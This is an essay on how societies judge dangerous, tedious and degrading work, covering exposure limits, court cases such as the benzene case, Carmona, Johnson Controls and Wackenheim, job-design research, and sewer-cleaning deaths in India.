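In 2001, Britain had a more elaborate procedure for dangerous substances. A scientific working group first asked whether a safe level of exposure existed. If it found none, as with many causes of cancer, the decision passed to a committee that weighed health against cost. Employers, employees and scientific experts sat on both bodies. The committee set the limit at a level that was practicable in the industry where exposure was hardest to control, so conditions in that industry in effect determined the maximum for everyone.

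The American statute sets no numerical limit on risk. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless industry could prove otherwise. An appeals court objected that Congress had not authorised "absolutely risk-free workplaces regardless of costs" (quoted in the Supreme Court's opinion, FindLaw). In 1980 the Supreme Court also ruled against the new limit. The law reporter ELR's summary of the case, *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), describes the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million as "sketchy at best".

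In the leading opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens held that OSHA must first show a significant risk at the existing level, because Congress had aimed to prevent significant harm, not to ensure absolute safety. According to the official summary published by Justia, he and two colleagues added that OSHA had to show that such a risk was more likely than not. The law review note *Safety Law-Occupational Safety and Health-The Benzene Case* records that Stevens had remarked at oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result". The dissenters complained that workers would now bear the burden of medical uncertainty. HSE's framework, by contrast, requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows.

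Stevens accepted that evidence could establish the size of a risk but not whether it was significant, a judgment he wrote would be "based largely on policy considerations". Justice William Rehnquist thought Congress should have made this basic political choice itself instead of handing it to an agency. OSHA later produced the risk estimates and brought in the limit of 1 part per million in 1987.

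Stevens gave odds of one in a thousand as an example of a risk that a reasonable person might well find significant, and OSHA has used that figure as a guide ever since. The British limit is also one in a thousand, but HSE applies it to a single year and OSHA to a working life of 45 years. A British worker who spent 45 years at the limit would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. An activity above HSE's limit must normally change or stop, whereas OSHA may begin to regulate a risk above its figure, as far as is feasible.

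### Can higher pay settle it?

The obvious reason for the tenfold gap between workers and the public in Britain is that workers get something in return for the risk. HSE lists employment among the benefits for which people tolerate risk. Economists express the idea more exactly as a compensating wage differential, the extra pay for an unpleasant or risky job. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that wages vary with the hardship and dirtiness of the work.

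Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, and people will take it only for another $1,000 a year. Ten thousand workers in that job receive an extra $10 million a year for a risk that will kill about one of them. If the employer can remove the hazard for less than $1,000 per worker a year, the employer saves money by removing it. If not, the workers have accepted the risk for the extra pay. No regulator or other outsider has to decide for them how much risk is too much.

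The argument works only if workers know the risk and can go elsewhere. Few people can judge their chance of leukaemia in twenty years. Someone with one job offer has nothing to bargain with, and poorer people will accept danger for less extra pay. A small premium can therefore reflect poverty rather than indifference to the risk.

Economists who compare workers with similar skills often find that riskier jobs pay more. ISHN's *Most dangerous jobs in the US*, a trade magazine's report on a study by an insurance adviser, notes that many of the most dangerous jobs pay well below the average wage. This is popular evidence against the theory that workers are paid extra for risk, but it doesn't compare similar workers, and those jobs might pay even less if they were safe. The premium does vary between groups of workers. Joni Hersch and Kip Viscusi found in 2010 that Mexican immigrants to the United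 States faced a higher risk of death at work than other workers and received little extra pay for it. In 2024 Hispanic workers had a fatal injury rate of 4.3, against 3.3 for all workers, and more than two-thirds of the Hispanic workers killed were born abroad.

Automating dangerous work can therefore hurt the workers it protects. A well-informed logger who took the job for the extra pay loses that pay when a machine takes over, and may not feel rescued. A worker who gets no extra pay for the danger has a much stronger complaint about it, but usually also has fewer other jobs to turn to when this one disappears.

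### Remove the hazard or remove the worker

Safety specialists choose among remedies using a "hierarchy of controls", which ranks removing a hazard first and protective equipment last. The version used by NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, has five levels.

| Level | Measure | In a battery factory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elimination | Do away with the step that makes dust |
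| 2 | Substitution | Make batteries without lead |
| 3 | Engineering controls | Enclose the machines and extract the dust |
| 4 | Administrative controls | Limit each person's hours near the dust and test their blood |
| 5 | Protective equipment | Give out respirators |

The order reflects how much each measure depends on people doing everything right all day. An extractor fan protects even a worker who is tired or in a hurry, while a respirator works only if it fits and the worker keeps it on. British rules on hazardous substances follow the same order, but let an employer use a lower measure when a higher one is not reasonably practicable.

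Roboticists can reasonably cite the hierarchy in support of automation, because it ranks a machine that keeps people away from dust far above a mask. But it ranks any other way of getting rid of the dust at least as high. It also leaves out pay and employment, so a worker who loses their job to a machine counts as protected from lead. New measures can bring new risks too. HSE warns that banning one solvent may lead firms to use a worse one, and a warehouse robot that saves people walking may leave them lifting faster.

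Farm workers in California won a case of this kind without a machine taking over the work. Until 1975, many growers had crews thin and weed lettuce and sugar beet with a hoe whose handle was often little more than a foot long. Workers called it *el cortito*, "the short one". They had to bend double for hours at a time to use it, and many suffered permanent back injuries. Growers said the short handle made the work more accurate and that longer hoes would damage the crop. Workers suspected that growers wanted the short handle because it let a foreman see from across the field who had stood up to rest.

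In 1972 lawyers from California Rural Legal Assistance, a legal aid organisation, petitioned the state's safety authorities on the workers' behalf. The rules already forbade unsafe hand tools, and doctors gave evidence about the injuries. The state board rejected the petition because it took "unsafe" to mean only defective, so a short hoe in good repair counted as safe. In January 1975 the California Supreme Court rejected this interpretation in *Carmona v. Division of Industrial Safety*, ruling that a tool that injures people in normal use is also unsafe. The state banned the short hoe that spring, and growers switched to long-handled ones.

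A narrow description of the problem made the difference. The campaigners argued that the hoe's handle was too short. Had they argued that thinning lettuce was unfit for people, the natural remedy would have been a mechanical thinner, and many of them would have lost their work. The people with the bad backs also brought the claim themselves, and their remedy cost very little. But it didn't end all the stooping. Some growers had crews weed by hand, which required the same posture, and California did not restrict hand weeding until 2004, with exceptions that included organic farms.

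### Unfit for some people

Johnson Controls, an American battery maker, responded to the danger of lead by changing who could do the work. Lead can harm a developing fetus, and between 1979 and 1983 eight employees became pregnant while they had high levels of lead in their blood. The company at first warned women about the risk and let them decide. In 1982 it barred all women from jobs with lead exposure, and from jobs that could lead to promotion into them, unless they had medical proof that they could not bear children.

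The UAW union sued together with several employees. Mary Craig had chosen to be sterilised to keep her job. Elsie Nason, who was 50 and divorced, had lost pay when the company moved her away from lead. Donald Penney had wanted to become a father, but the company had refused him leave to lower his lead level. His case showed a flaw in the company's reasoning, since there was evidence that lead also damages men's ability to have healthy children.

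In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), all nine Supreme Court justices ruled against the employer, though they disagreed about the reasons. American law lets an employer exclude one sex only if sex affects the ability to do the job. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that fertile women made batteries "as efficiently as anyone else", so the risk of harm did not justify excluding them. He wrote that decisions about future children "must be left to the parents who conceive, bear, support, and raise them".

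The ruling denied the employer the authority to decide for women how to respond to the danger of lead, but didn't dispute the danger itself. One objection is that a fetus cannot consent, so the risk is not only the mother's to accept. The majority trusted parents to weigh that risk more than it trusted a company that also had lawsuits to worry about. A more practical difficulty is that the judgment did nothing to reduce the lead in the air. Women got the same choice as men, between a well-paid job with lead and a worse one without it. Lower exposure for everyone would have protected the fetus, Penney and the women who needed the wages. Nakajima and colleagues point out that many older safety limits used men as the reference and may be unsafe for women. There too, an employer can either exclude women or tighten the limit.

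Governments had long preferred exclusion in mining. Britain banned women and girls from working underground in 1842, after an inquiry whose accounts of half-dressed women working beside men shocked the public as much as its accounts of injuries. In 1935 the International Labour Organization (ILO) made such a ban international with its Underground Work (Women) Convention, which barred every woman, "whatever her age", from underground work in any mine. Governments could exempt managers, health and welfare staff, students in training and others who occasionally went down for non-manual work. Women managers could therefore breathe the same air that miners did, so the danger of that air does not easily explain the ban.

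Nearly a hundred countries ratified the convention. Many later withdrew as they adopted equal-treatment laws, including Canada, Britain and Australia in the 1970s and 1980s. Austria kept a general ban and defended it partly by arguing that women are on average physically weaker. In 2005 the European Court of Justice ruled that the ban broke EU law. An average difference can't show that a particular woman is unable to do the work. Nobody uses group averages to bar men from dangerous jobs, though men accounted for 92% of deaths from work injuries in the United States in 2024.

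The ILO formally abrogated the convention in 2024. For almost ninety years, it had barred women from working underground because of rock falls and coal dust, while men continued to work there exposed to both. The ILO's 1995 convention on safety in mines covers all miners and gives each of them the right to leave any part of a mine that they reasonably believe to be seriously dangerous.

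## Is tedium a property of the task?

No agency measures boredom the way the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts deaths, so calling a task dull requires a definition. Nakajima and colleagues found that social scientists often equate dull work with drudgery, meaning work that is repetitive and lacks autonomy. Repetition seems to be a property of the task, since someone who drives the same screw into the same hole all day repeats the movement under any employer. Autonomy depends on the employer, who can set the pace and order of the work or leave both to the worker. Political theorists have also defined drudgery as labour in which people don't use or develop their abilities. By that definition, the same work could be drudgery for an expert but not for a beginner who is still learning from it.

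If repetition makes work dull, an obvious remedy is to have a machine do it. If the cause is a lack of autonomy, the employer could give workers more say without changing the task. If dullness depends on the person, someone else could do the work, as Taylor recommended for handling pig iron.

### A score for motivating work

Hackman and Oldham (1974), in *The Job Diagnostic Survey*, published a questionnaire for measuring how far a job motivates the person who does it. Employees rate their job from 1 to 7 on five characteristics:

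- Skill variety: how many different activities and skills the job involves.
- Task identity: how far the worker completes a whole piece of work with a visible result.
- Task significance: how much the work affects other people.
- Autonomy: how free the worker is to schedule the work and choose the method.
- Feedback: how clearly the work itself lets the worker see how well they are doing.

In Hackman and Oldham's theory, known as the job characteristics model, the first three make work feel meaningful. Autonomy makes people feel responsible for the outcome, and feedback lets them know what the outcome is. They combined the ratings in a formula:

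Motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

The result can range from 1 to 343. A high rating for significance can make up for low variety, because the formula averages the two. Nothing can fully make up for a lack of autonomy or feedback, because the formula multiplies by them. A job with an autonomy rating of 1 can't score above 49, however varied and important it is.

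Suppose someone packs medicines for the wards in a hospital pharmacy. The job has little variety (2), but the packer completes whole orders (5) and patients depend on them (6). The supervisor decides the sequence and pace (2), and the packer sometimes hears about mistakes (3). The average of the first three ratings is 4.33, so the score is 4.33 × 2 × 3 = 26. If the supervisor lets the packer plan the day, autonomy rises to 5 and the score to 65, even though the packer's hands make the same movements.

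| Change to the job | Score by the formula | Simple sum of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 18 |
| Autonomy rises from 2 to 5 | 65 | 21 |
| Feedback rises from 3 to 6 | 52 | 21 |
| Skill variety rises from 2 to 5 | 32 | 21 |

The formula predicts that giving the packer control does far more good than giving the packer a wider range of tasks, whereas simple addition predicts that the two are equally useful. An employer choosing between them therefore needs to know whether multiplying is correct.

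### The evidence for the model

Most of the evidence is against multiplying the ratings. Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust (2001), in *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model*, found no stated reason for the formula in the literature. They report that Fried and Ferris, who pooled nearly 200 studies in 1987, predicted work outcomes better by adding the ratings than by multiplying them. A study of 94 nursing employees had favoured multiplication for one statistical purpose, but a replication with 1,193 blue-collar men in Ontario favoured addition.

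Multiplication also makes the result depend on the arbitrary choice of where the scale starts. If the same answers ran from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the packer's score would rise from 6.7 to 26.7 when autonomy improved. The same change would multiply the score by four instead of two and a half. The jump from 26 to 65 therefore doesn't measure how much better the packer's day has become.

The model's main claim has held up much better than its formula. Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson (2007), in *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features*, pooled 259 studies. Parker (2014), in *Beyond Motivation*, summarises the results as showing that most or all of the five characteristics are associated with greater satisfaction and motivation. Motivational characteristics of this kind accounted for 34% of the differences in job satisfaction. Social characteristics, such as support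 from colleagues, which Hackman and Oldham had left out of the formula, accounted for another 17%. According to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR, Humphrey and colleagues named autonomy and social support as the two best predictors of job satisfaction.

Most of these studies surveyed people only once, so a contented worker might rate both the job and their satisfaction generously. But Parker notes that studies that followed workers over time, or compared them before and after a change, also found that richer jobs improved their attitudes. The effect on output is less certain, because only autonomy was related to objectively measured performance.

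### Do some people not mind?

Hackman and Oldham did not expect everyone to want a richer job. They thought people who value accomplishment and learning would respond well to one, while others might find it worrying and feel overstretched. They called this difference "growth need strength" and included questions to measure it. The idea is much politer than Taylor's comparison of labourers to oxen, but an employer could use it the same way, to justify giving monotonous work to people who supposedly don't want anything better.

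Researchers have found little support for the idea that growth need changes how people respond to their jobs, and three meta-analyses reached inconsistent conclusions about it. Boonzaier and colleagues point out that Hackman and Oldham themselves, in 1976, saw no reason to expect richer jobs to do any group more harm than good. The lack of support may come partly from the questionnaire, because people who have just written that they value variety and that their job has plenty of it can hardly then write that they are dissatisfied.

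People may still differ in ways that this measure misses. Parker reports that individual differences affect how people respond to the design of their work, though not consistently across studies. She also mentions an untested proposal that a simple job does little harm early in a career if the worker sees it as a step towards a better one. If that is true, how tedious a packing job is depends partly on what the packer expects to do next.

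### Demands and control

Hackman and Oldham's formula has no term for how hard people have to work. Karasek's *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (1979) puts the pressure of the work on one axis and the worker's control over it on the other. Karasek called this control decision latitude, which includes both the authority to make decisions and the chance to use skill.

| | Low demands | High demands |
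|---|---|---|
| Little control | Passive job | High-strain job |
| Much control | Low-strain job | Active job |

Jobs that give workers little control can be dull whether they are passive, like guarding an empty car park, or high-strain, like repeating one operation on a fast assembly line. Karasek predicted that high-strain jobs would make people ill because workers face pressure they can't do anything about. He expected people in passive jobs to become less active and solve fewer problems, both at work and outside it.

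He tested the model on surveys of American men in 1972 and Swedish men in 1968 and 1974, leaving out women because housework complicated their results. Exhaustion and depression were concentrated among men with heavy demands and little control. In the tenth of American jobs with the most strain, 43% of men had frequent symptoms of depression, compared with 17% in the tenth with the least. The Swedish figures were 30% and 11%. Swedish men in high-strain jobs also took more sick days and used more tranquillisers and sleeping pills.

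Karasek had two answers to the objection that unhappy people might describe any job as oppressive. In the Swedish data, he got much the same results when he replaced the men's own descriptions with experts' ratings of the skill each occupation required. The surveyors had also interviewed the same men twice, six years apart. Those whose jobs had become more of a strain tended to develop symptoms, while those whose jobs had eased tended to lose them. A fixed trait such as a gloomy temperament would not explain those changes, although some other event in the men's lives might.

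Men in passive jobs were more often dissatisfied but showed no marked increase in strain symptoms. On these figures, tedium without pressure makes people unhappy with their work, and the clearest damage to mental health comes when they also have too much to do. Karasek concluded that employers could reduce strain by giving workers more control, without cutting the amount of work. But he found only moderate evidence that high demands and low control together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

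### On the assembly line

The assembly line is the usual example of tedious work. For *By Days I Make the Cars*, a researcher worked on a car assembly line for five months, interviewed 22 of the workers at length and, on one day, gave a questionnaire to everyone on both shifts of the final assembly complex, receiving 209 usable replies. The workers' feelings centred on the job itself, the company and the union. When they discussed possible changes, most talked about how supervisors and managers behaved or general changes to the plant, and they weren't sure how to make them happen.

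The workers may have taken the assembly line for granted and complained only about what they thought could change. But their answers would be odd if repetition were the whole problem, since a kinder foreman does not make a movement less repetitive.

More recently, Welfare, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Consider the Human Work Experience When Integrating Robotics in the Workplace*, interviewed 50 assembly workers at a large American factory where people did nearly everything by hand. Repetitive work was among their main complaints, along with feeling rushed and dangers to health and safety. In surveys about AI, repetitiveness is also linked to wanting a task automated. But the assembly workers liked talking to each other, moving about, solving problems, varying their tasks and building things with their hands. In this factory, delivering materials and fetching parts gave people a chance to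 talk. An engineer who saw a person walking to a shelf and back all day might propose a robot cart, which would take away the exercise and the conversation.

The interviews averaged eight and a half minutes, which is a short time to find out what a job means to someone. The workers' complaint about repetition is still good evidence that outsiders aren't the only people who mind it. Parker quotes a Ford worker who, after three years of ten-hour days, called his job "just the most boring work you can do".

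The layout of a factory can also make the same product more or less tedious to assemble. In an electronics plant that Neumann (2004) studied, automation eliminated some monotonous work and raised output. But the plant also moved to serial flow, in which each product passes along a row of stations, and the remaining manual work became more repetitive. The physical load on workers' shoulders rose by 14%, despite efforts to design the stations well. Some firms have instead tried to make the work less tedious. *An Experiment in Work Satisfaction*, published by Scientific American in 1975, describes a Swedish plant that tried a new way of organising work, at a time when boredom on assembly lines was driving people to quit or stay away.

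### What outsiders miss

Outsiders can observe repetition fairly well. Fried and Ferris found a median correlation of 0.63 between workers' ratings of their jobs and the ratings that supervisors, colleagues or researchers gave the same jobs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is fairly close, but these raters answered specific questions, and many knew the work. People who call a task dull from a distance have neither advantage and are usually guessing how it feels.

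Nakajima and colleagues describe Khandelwal's 2024 ethnography of women in India who cook on wood stoves. Collecting the wood can mean walking for miles, and an outsider would probably call it drudgery. For some of the women, though, the walk was an essential time for company and mutual support. They also used the stoves, despite the well-known health risks, because these gave them flexibility and control over their work.

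The women valued the company and independence they had while carrying wood, but they might be glad to have both without the load, so their account does not show that the carrying itself is pleasant. A new stove that saved them the walk would also take away the company, unless they found another occasion to meet. Their reasons for valuing the walk also don't reduce the harm from the smoke, which is a separate complaint and needs its own remedy.

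Mike Rose, who wrote about the intelligence that manual and service work requires, warned that the words people use for occupations lead them to overlook the thinking involved and to assume that routine work must be mindless. A visitor to an electrician's workshop, for example, might mistake moments of quiet, routine concentration for dullness. Scholars of craft similarly argue that people build skill by repeating a process they can concentrate on. This defence of routine is more convincing for tasks that people can get better at than for a movement they master in a morning and repeat for ten years. Karasek assumed that even skilled work stops challenging people after constant repetition.

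Eric Hoffer, the longshoreman who objected to matching dull people with dull work, defended routine on other grounds. He wrote that there was "no evidence that people who achieve much crave" eventful lives, and thought the opposite was nearer the truth. Routine can leave the mind free, so a person with something to think about may prefer it to a job that demands constant attention. Hoffer had a great deal to think about, but his case is weaker for people whose routine is too fast or noisy to let their thoughts wander.

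An easy task can also be a rest from a hard one. Parker, discussing how to design a police officer's job, asks whether routine tasks could be mixed with complex ones so that the demands do not overwhelm the officer, but she does not report a trial of this. Plausibly, half an hour of filing is a relief after a violent arrest, while eight hours of it is miserable. If so, how tedious filing is depends on how much of it a person does and what they do before and after. Karasek's Swedish and American data offer some indirect support, since symptoms were least common where demands were low and control was high. However, he also noticed a small rise in dissatisfaction among the men with the least strain, and suggested that a few jobs may be too comfortable.

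### The cost of getting used to it

Defences of routine rely heavily on what workers report, but people adjust to monotony. Someone who has packed boxes for twenty years may have stopped expecting work to be interesting, and may call the job fine because they compare it with unemployment. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. Others may know they are miserable but not admit it. Karasek thought people probably underreported depression in his surveys because some answers are more socially acceptable than others.

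The workers with the least control may also be the least able to complain. *Precarious Employment and Psychosocial Hazards*, a study in Stockholm County, found that people in more precarious employment were more likely to have passive work. The study surveyed people at one point in time, so it could not show whether insecure jobs are designed to be passive or whether people with few options end up in insecure, passive jobs.

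Evidence that contented workers have merely adjusted to their work has to come from something other than their contentment, such as their behaviour. Otherwise the argument, like Wilde's claim about the cheerful crossing sweeper, cannot be refuted. Parker reports that low autonomy increases absence and that enriching jobs can reduce turnover. She also quotes a personnel director at a slaughterhouse with about a hundred injuries a year, who attributed most of them to inexperience and to repetition, because people who always do the same job "stop thinking". That is one manager's opinion, but it suggests that repetitive work could injure people who never feel bored.

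Health in old age is another source of evidence. Zacher and Sheftel (2026), in *Gendered exposure to occupational strain, education, and incident dementia risk*, followed 9,066 Americans aged 65 and over who did not have dementia in 2000. They classified each person's longest-held job by Karasek's four types, using scores for whole occupations from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, so the results do not depend on whether anyone remembered being bored. After adjusting for education and childhood circumstances, they estimated that men aged 80 had a 5.6% chance of developing dementia between one survey and the next, about two years later, if they had held a passive job, and a 3.5% chance if they had held a low-strain job.

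Women who had held passive jobs had no clearly higher risk of dementia than women in low-strain or active jobs, and a lower risk than women who had never had paid work. The difference between men and women was too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. Men who were already less mentally agile may also have ended up in passive jobs, and the researchers could adjust for that only roughly. They also didn't measure boredom. They defined passive jobs as those that require little independence, skill, attention or accuracy, and a job can fit that definition without being repetitive. The study makes it reasonable to worry that undemanding work with little control harms some people who never complain of it, but it can't show that the work caused the dementia.

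### The European rule on monotonous work

European Union law treats monotony as a matter of health and safety. Directive 89/391, adopted in 1989, sets out the general principles that employers must follow to protect workers. Article 6(2)(d) requires "adapting the work to the individual", especially in the design of workplaces and the choice of equipment and production methods. The aims it lists include "alleviating monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate" and reducing their effect on health.

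Somebody else sets the pace of work at a predetermined rate, so the article covers a lack of control as well as repetition. An employer could comply by letting people vary their pace, rotating them between stations or combining several short operations into a longer one. Buying a machine could also count, since the article mentions the choice of equipment, but after a change like the one in Neumann's electronics plant, the employer would still have to deal with the monotony at the remaining stations.

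The directive does not define monotonous work or limit how much of it a person may do. One principle in its list requires employers to replace the dangerous with "the non-dangerous or the less dangerous", while another requires them only to alleviate monotony, by fitting the work to the person who does it. An employer will usually have to ask a worker to find out whether a routine wears them down or gives them a rest.

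## Can work be beneath human dignity if the worker wants it?

Workers can say whether a task bores them, but their word is weaker evidence of whether it demeans them, because calling a task demeaning is partly a claim about how other people see those who do it. Someone may want to keep a job that neighbours, judges or engineers think nobody should do.

### How necessary work becomes shameful

The American sociologist Everett Hughes called such work "dirty work". His essay "Good People and Dirty Work" (1962) began with an extreme case, the Nazi concentration camps, and with Germans who were ashamed of the camps but had preferred not to know much about them. Hughes argued that people who do a society's dirty work often act as agents for everyone else, who benefit from the work while leaving the shame to the workers. Nakajima and colleagues call this "moral outsourcing", and note that much of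 the work happens at night or out of sight, as in slaughterhouses and prisons. Online content moderation is a newer example.

In 1999 Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner divided the stigma of dirty work into three kinds. Physical taint comes from contact with rubbish, death or sewage, or from noxious conditions. Social taint comes from servile work or from dealing with stigmatised people, as prison officers do. Moral taint attaches to work that people consider sinful, deceptive or intrusive, such as debt collection, which counts as dirty work even when it is done in a clean office.

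Tainted jobs usually have lower prestige than others, but surgeons and lobbyists are exceptions. Funeral directors and butchers both handle the dead, but Americans rate funeral directors much more highly. In a US survey that scores occupations from 0 to 100, embalmers get 25, refuse collectors 34 and personal care aides 47. The stigma of nursing differs between North America and Bangladesh, and the stigma of tattooing has changed over time. Contact with dirt or bodies therefore can't fully explain these differences.

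Ashforth and Kreiner also asked how people in such jobs keep their self-respect, and described three ways of thinking that workers share. Reframing gives the work a better meaning, as when refuse collectors take pride in protecting the environment. Recalibrating changes the standard, so that a small but valued part of the job counts for more than a large unpleasant part. Refocusing shifts attention to something that carries no stigma, such as the pay or the company. Nakajima and colleagues cite an ethnography of New York sanitation workers, who were proud of their work but felt invisible to the people they served. In Sri Lanka, women in export garment factories found meaning and community there, although others stereotyped them as immoral.

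A worker's pride may be partly a defence against stigma, so it doesn't show that the stigma is harmless, though a worker in a stigmatized job doesn't necessarily feel degraded. Pride probably comes more easily to a city employee in New York than to someone who lives by picking through rubbish. Thinking differently about the job also doesn't stop other people from mistreating waste pickers. In a study of waste pickers in Bogotá and Durban, 80% reported repeated public harassment and 97% called social exclusion a significant problem.

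### Wackenheim v. France

In July 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a 24-year-old Frenchman with dwarfism, began working in "dwarf tossing" shows. He wore protective clothing, and nightclub customers picked him up by a handle and threw him onto an air bed. That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned a show at a local club. The mayor of Aix-en-Provence banned another in January 1992.

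Wackenheim and his employer challenged both bans and won at first. The Versailles court held that even an affront to dignity would not justify a ban without particular local circumstances. The Marseille court found no affront to dignity. On 27 October 1995, France's highest administrative court overturned both judgments.

In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), the Conseil d'État held that respect for human dignity is part of the public order that mayors must protect. It found that a show that used a person with a disability, presented as such, as a projectile violated dignity by its very purpose. A mayor could therefore ban the show without any local reason, even though Wackenheim, the man being thrown, had protective equipment, took part freely and was paid. According to the town of Morsang-sur-Orge (2025), no earlier ruling had made dignity part of public order.

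The judgment gives little argument for these conclusions. Most of the argument is in the independent opinion that Patrick Frydman, a member of the court, wrote for his colleagues. Frydman (1995), in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, argued that the customers had come to handle a person like a suitcase, not to see how far they could throw a weight, and that the advertising exploited Wackenheim's disability. He considered Wackenheim's consent legally irrelevant, since a victim's consent to violence does not stop it from being a crime. He thought that dignity could not be for sale, and that the wage made the show worse.

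Wackenheim replied that he had been lonely and unemployed before the company hired him. He said the job had given him a place in a troupe, 20,000 francs a month and the first real ambitions of his life, and that he lost them because of the bans. He added that the interior minister, who had urged the bans, would struggle to find him other work because the police had a minimum height requirement. Frydman found this argument morally embarrassing but unconvincing. He wrote that dignity was an absolute concept and could not give way to each person's own view of it.

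Yet Frydman also wrote that only each person's inner conviction could settle whether the show was degrading. He recalled that the same court had upheld a ban on a boxing match in 1924, calling the fight brutal and sometimes savage, and he admitted that this assessment had become dated. He thought that a century earlier, people had found erotic shows more shocking than fairground displays of people with unusual bodies, and that the reverse had since become true. If the threshold can move that far, a mayor can't work out what violates dignity just from the principle that dignity is absolute.

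Frydman's better argument was that the show encouraged spectators to see people with dwarfism as second-rate human beings, and that one man's advantage could not justify humiliating a whole community. This argument did not require him to know Wackenheim's interests better than Wackenheim did. France's national association of people of short stature and Mimie Mathy, a well-known actress with dwarfism, had protested, and Wackenheim could not consent on their behalf. The protests show that others felt insulted, but not that the performances led anyone to treat them worse.

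Wackenheim then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He argued that there was no work for people with dwarfism in France and that "dignity consists in having a job". In *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the committee ruled most of his complaints inadmissible and considered only whether the ban was discriminatory. It found no discrimination, because people with dwarfism were "the only persons capable of being thrown". It also accepted that France had needed the ban to protect public order, including dignity. The committee acknowledged that similar grounds might justify banning other activities that remained legal, but did not think this made the ban discriminatory.

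The committee did not decide whether unemployment was a greater indignity than the work. France had argued that the covenant does not protect freedom of employment, so Wackenheim had little in it to rely on. By then the company had stopped organising the shows, and he was out of work.

### Sewers and latrines in India

Unlike a nightclub show, emptying latrines and unblocking sewers is necessary work, whether people or machines do it. In India, "manual scavenging" means removing human excreta by hand from insanitary latrines, open drains or pits. Most of the people who do it are Dalits, whom the caste system treats as untouchable, and many have inherited the work from their parents.

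Parliament first banned the practice in 1993, with an Act against building dry latrines or employing people to clean them by hand. The Act applied only in states that adopted it. A second Act, in force from December 2013, broadened the definition, extended the ban to the hazardous cleaning of sewers and septic tanks, and promised rehabilitation to the people who had done the work. According to Outlook India's *No Manual Scavenger, Hence No Scavenging Deaths*, the law ordinarily forbids anybody to go down a sewer, and in exceptional cases it requires full protective clothing, an oxygen cylinder and an ambulance standing by.

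In July 2026 the government told the lower house that 498 workers had died cleaning sewers and septic tanks since the start of 2019. It added, "No death has been reported due to manual scavenging." NDTV's *Nearly 500 Died While Cleaning Sewers Or Septic Tanks Since 2019* (2026) explains that the government counts cleaning a sewer without the required equipment as "hazardous cleaning", a separate category from manual scavenging. A survey of every district in 2024–25 found no manual scavengers, whereas surveys in 2013 and 2018 had identified 58,098.

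The Safai Karmachari Andolan (SKA), a campaign organisation whose name means "sanitation workers' movement", counts many more deaths.

| Period | Government count | SKA count |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 47 | 121 |
| January–June 2026 | 16 | 98 |
| January 2021 to mid-2026 | 332 | 593 |

SKA's count for 2025 comes from The Wire (2026). *Stop Killing Us* (Pillai, 2026) reports that SKA had counted 113 deaths by late July, and subtracting the 15 in July gives the 98 in the table. The totals in the last row may cover slightly different periods. The Wire reports that SKA's leader, Bezwada Wilson, described the 593 deaths as the total up to 27 July. The government's figure stops at the end of June, but July's deaths would explain only a small part of the gap.

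*Sewer Deaths Continue Unabated* (The Mooknayak, 2026) reports that a second campaign group documented 66 deaths between February and July 2026, fewer than SKA found but well above the official figure for the first half of the year. By 20 October the official count for 2026 had reached 31, and full compensation had been paid in only nine cases (Pandey, 2026, *31 Sewer And Septic Tank Cleaning Deaths Reported In 2026*). Officials have a reason to undercount, because recording such a death may also mean recording an offence and a debt of 3 million rupees to the family. Campaigners, on the other hand, have an incentive to include doubtful cases.

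The disagreement affects how to judge NAMASTE, the government's mechanisation scheme. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that it launched the scheme in 2023 to ensure the "safety and dignity" of sanitation workers. According to PIB, the government's press bureau, the scheme provides training, protective kits, health insurance and money for machinery, and has a budget of about 3.5 billion rupees over three years. In the official figures, annual deaths fell from 88 in 2022 to 47 in 2025, but Wilson says deaths have risen since the scheme began. The government has profiled 89,915 sewer and septic tank workers under the scheme but has set no deadline for full mechanisation.

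In October 2023 the Supreme Court issued 14 directions for ending manual scavenging and raised compensation for a death from 1 million to 3 million rupees. On 27 July 2026 it ordered the chief secretaries of 15 states to explain why it should not begin contempt proceedings against them, as Yadav reports in *Supreme Court issues contempt notices to 15 States*. The judges said their directions "do not appear to have percolated".

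Suction trucks can already empty many septic tanks, and in 2018 Genrobotics, a company in Kerala, introduced Bandicoot, a robot that cleans manholes. An operator at street level lowers it in and controls an arm that scoops out the waste, so nobody has to breathe the gases that kill sewer workers. But as with the chimney sweeps' brush, inventing a machine has not been enough to end the practice. An employer who can cheaply send a man down has little reason to hire a machine unless breaking the law costs more. The government says police registered 193 cases over hazardous cleaning in five years, far fewer than even its own count of deaths.

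### The task, the caste or the missing equipment

Under the 2013 Act, someone who cleans excreta with government-specified devices and protective gear does not count as a manual scavenger. By that definition, the wrong is the lack of equipment. Better equipment is worth insisting on because it would save lives, but it would not change who gets the job. SKA blames the deaths on both poor safety and the caste-based nature of the work.

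The government told parliament in March 2026 that sanitation is "occupation based" rather than caste-based, The Wire reports, but its own data make that hard to believe. Of about 38,000 sewer and septic tank workers whom officials had profiled under NAMASTE, about 69% belonged to the Scheduled Castes, the official category that covers most Dalits, The Hindu reported in 2024. Scheduled Castes make up about a sixth of the population. The law does not assign anyone to a sewer by caste, but individuals' free choices alone are unlikely to have produced such a lopsided workforce.

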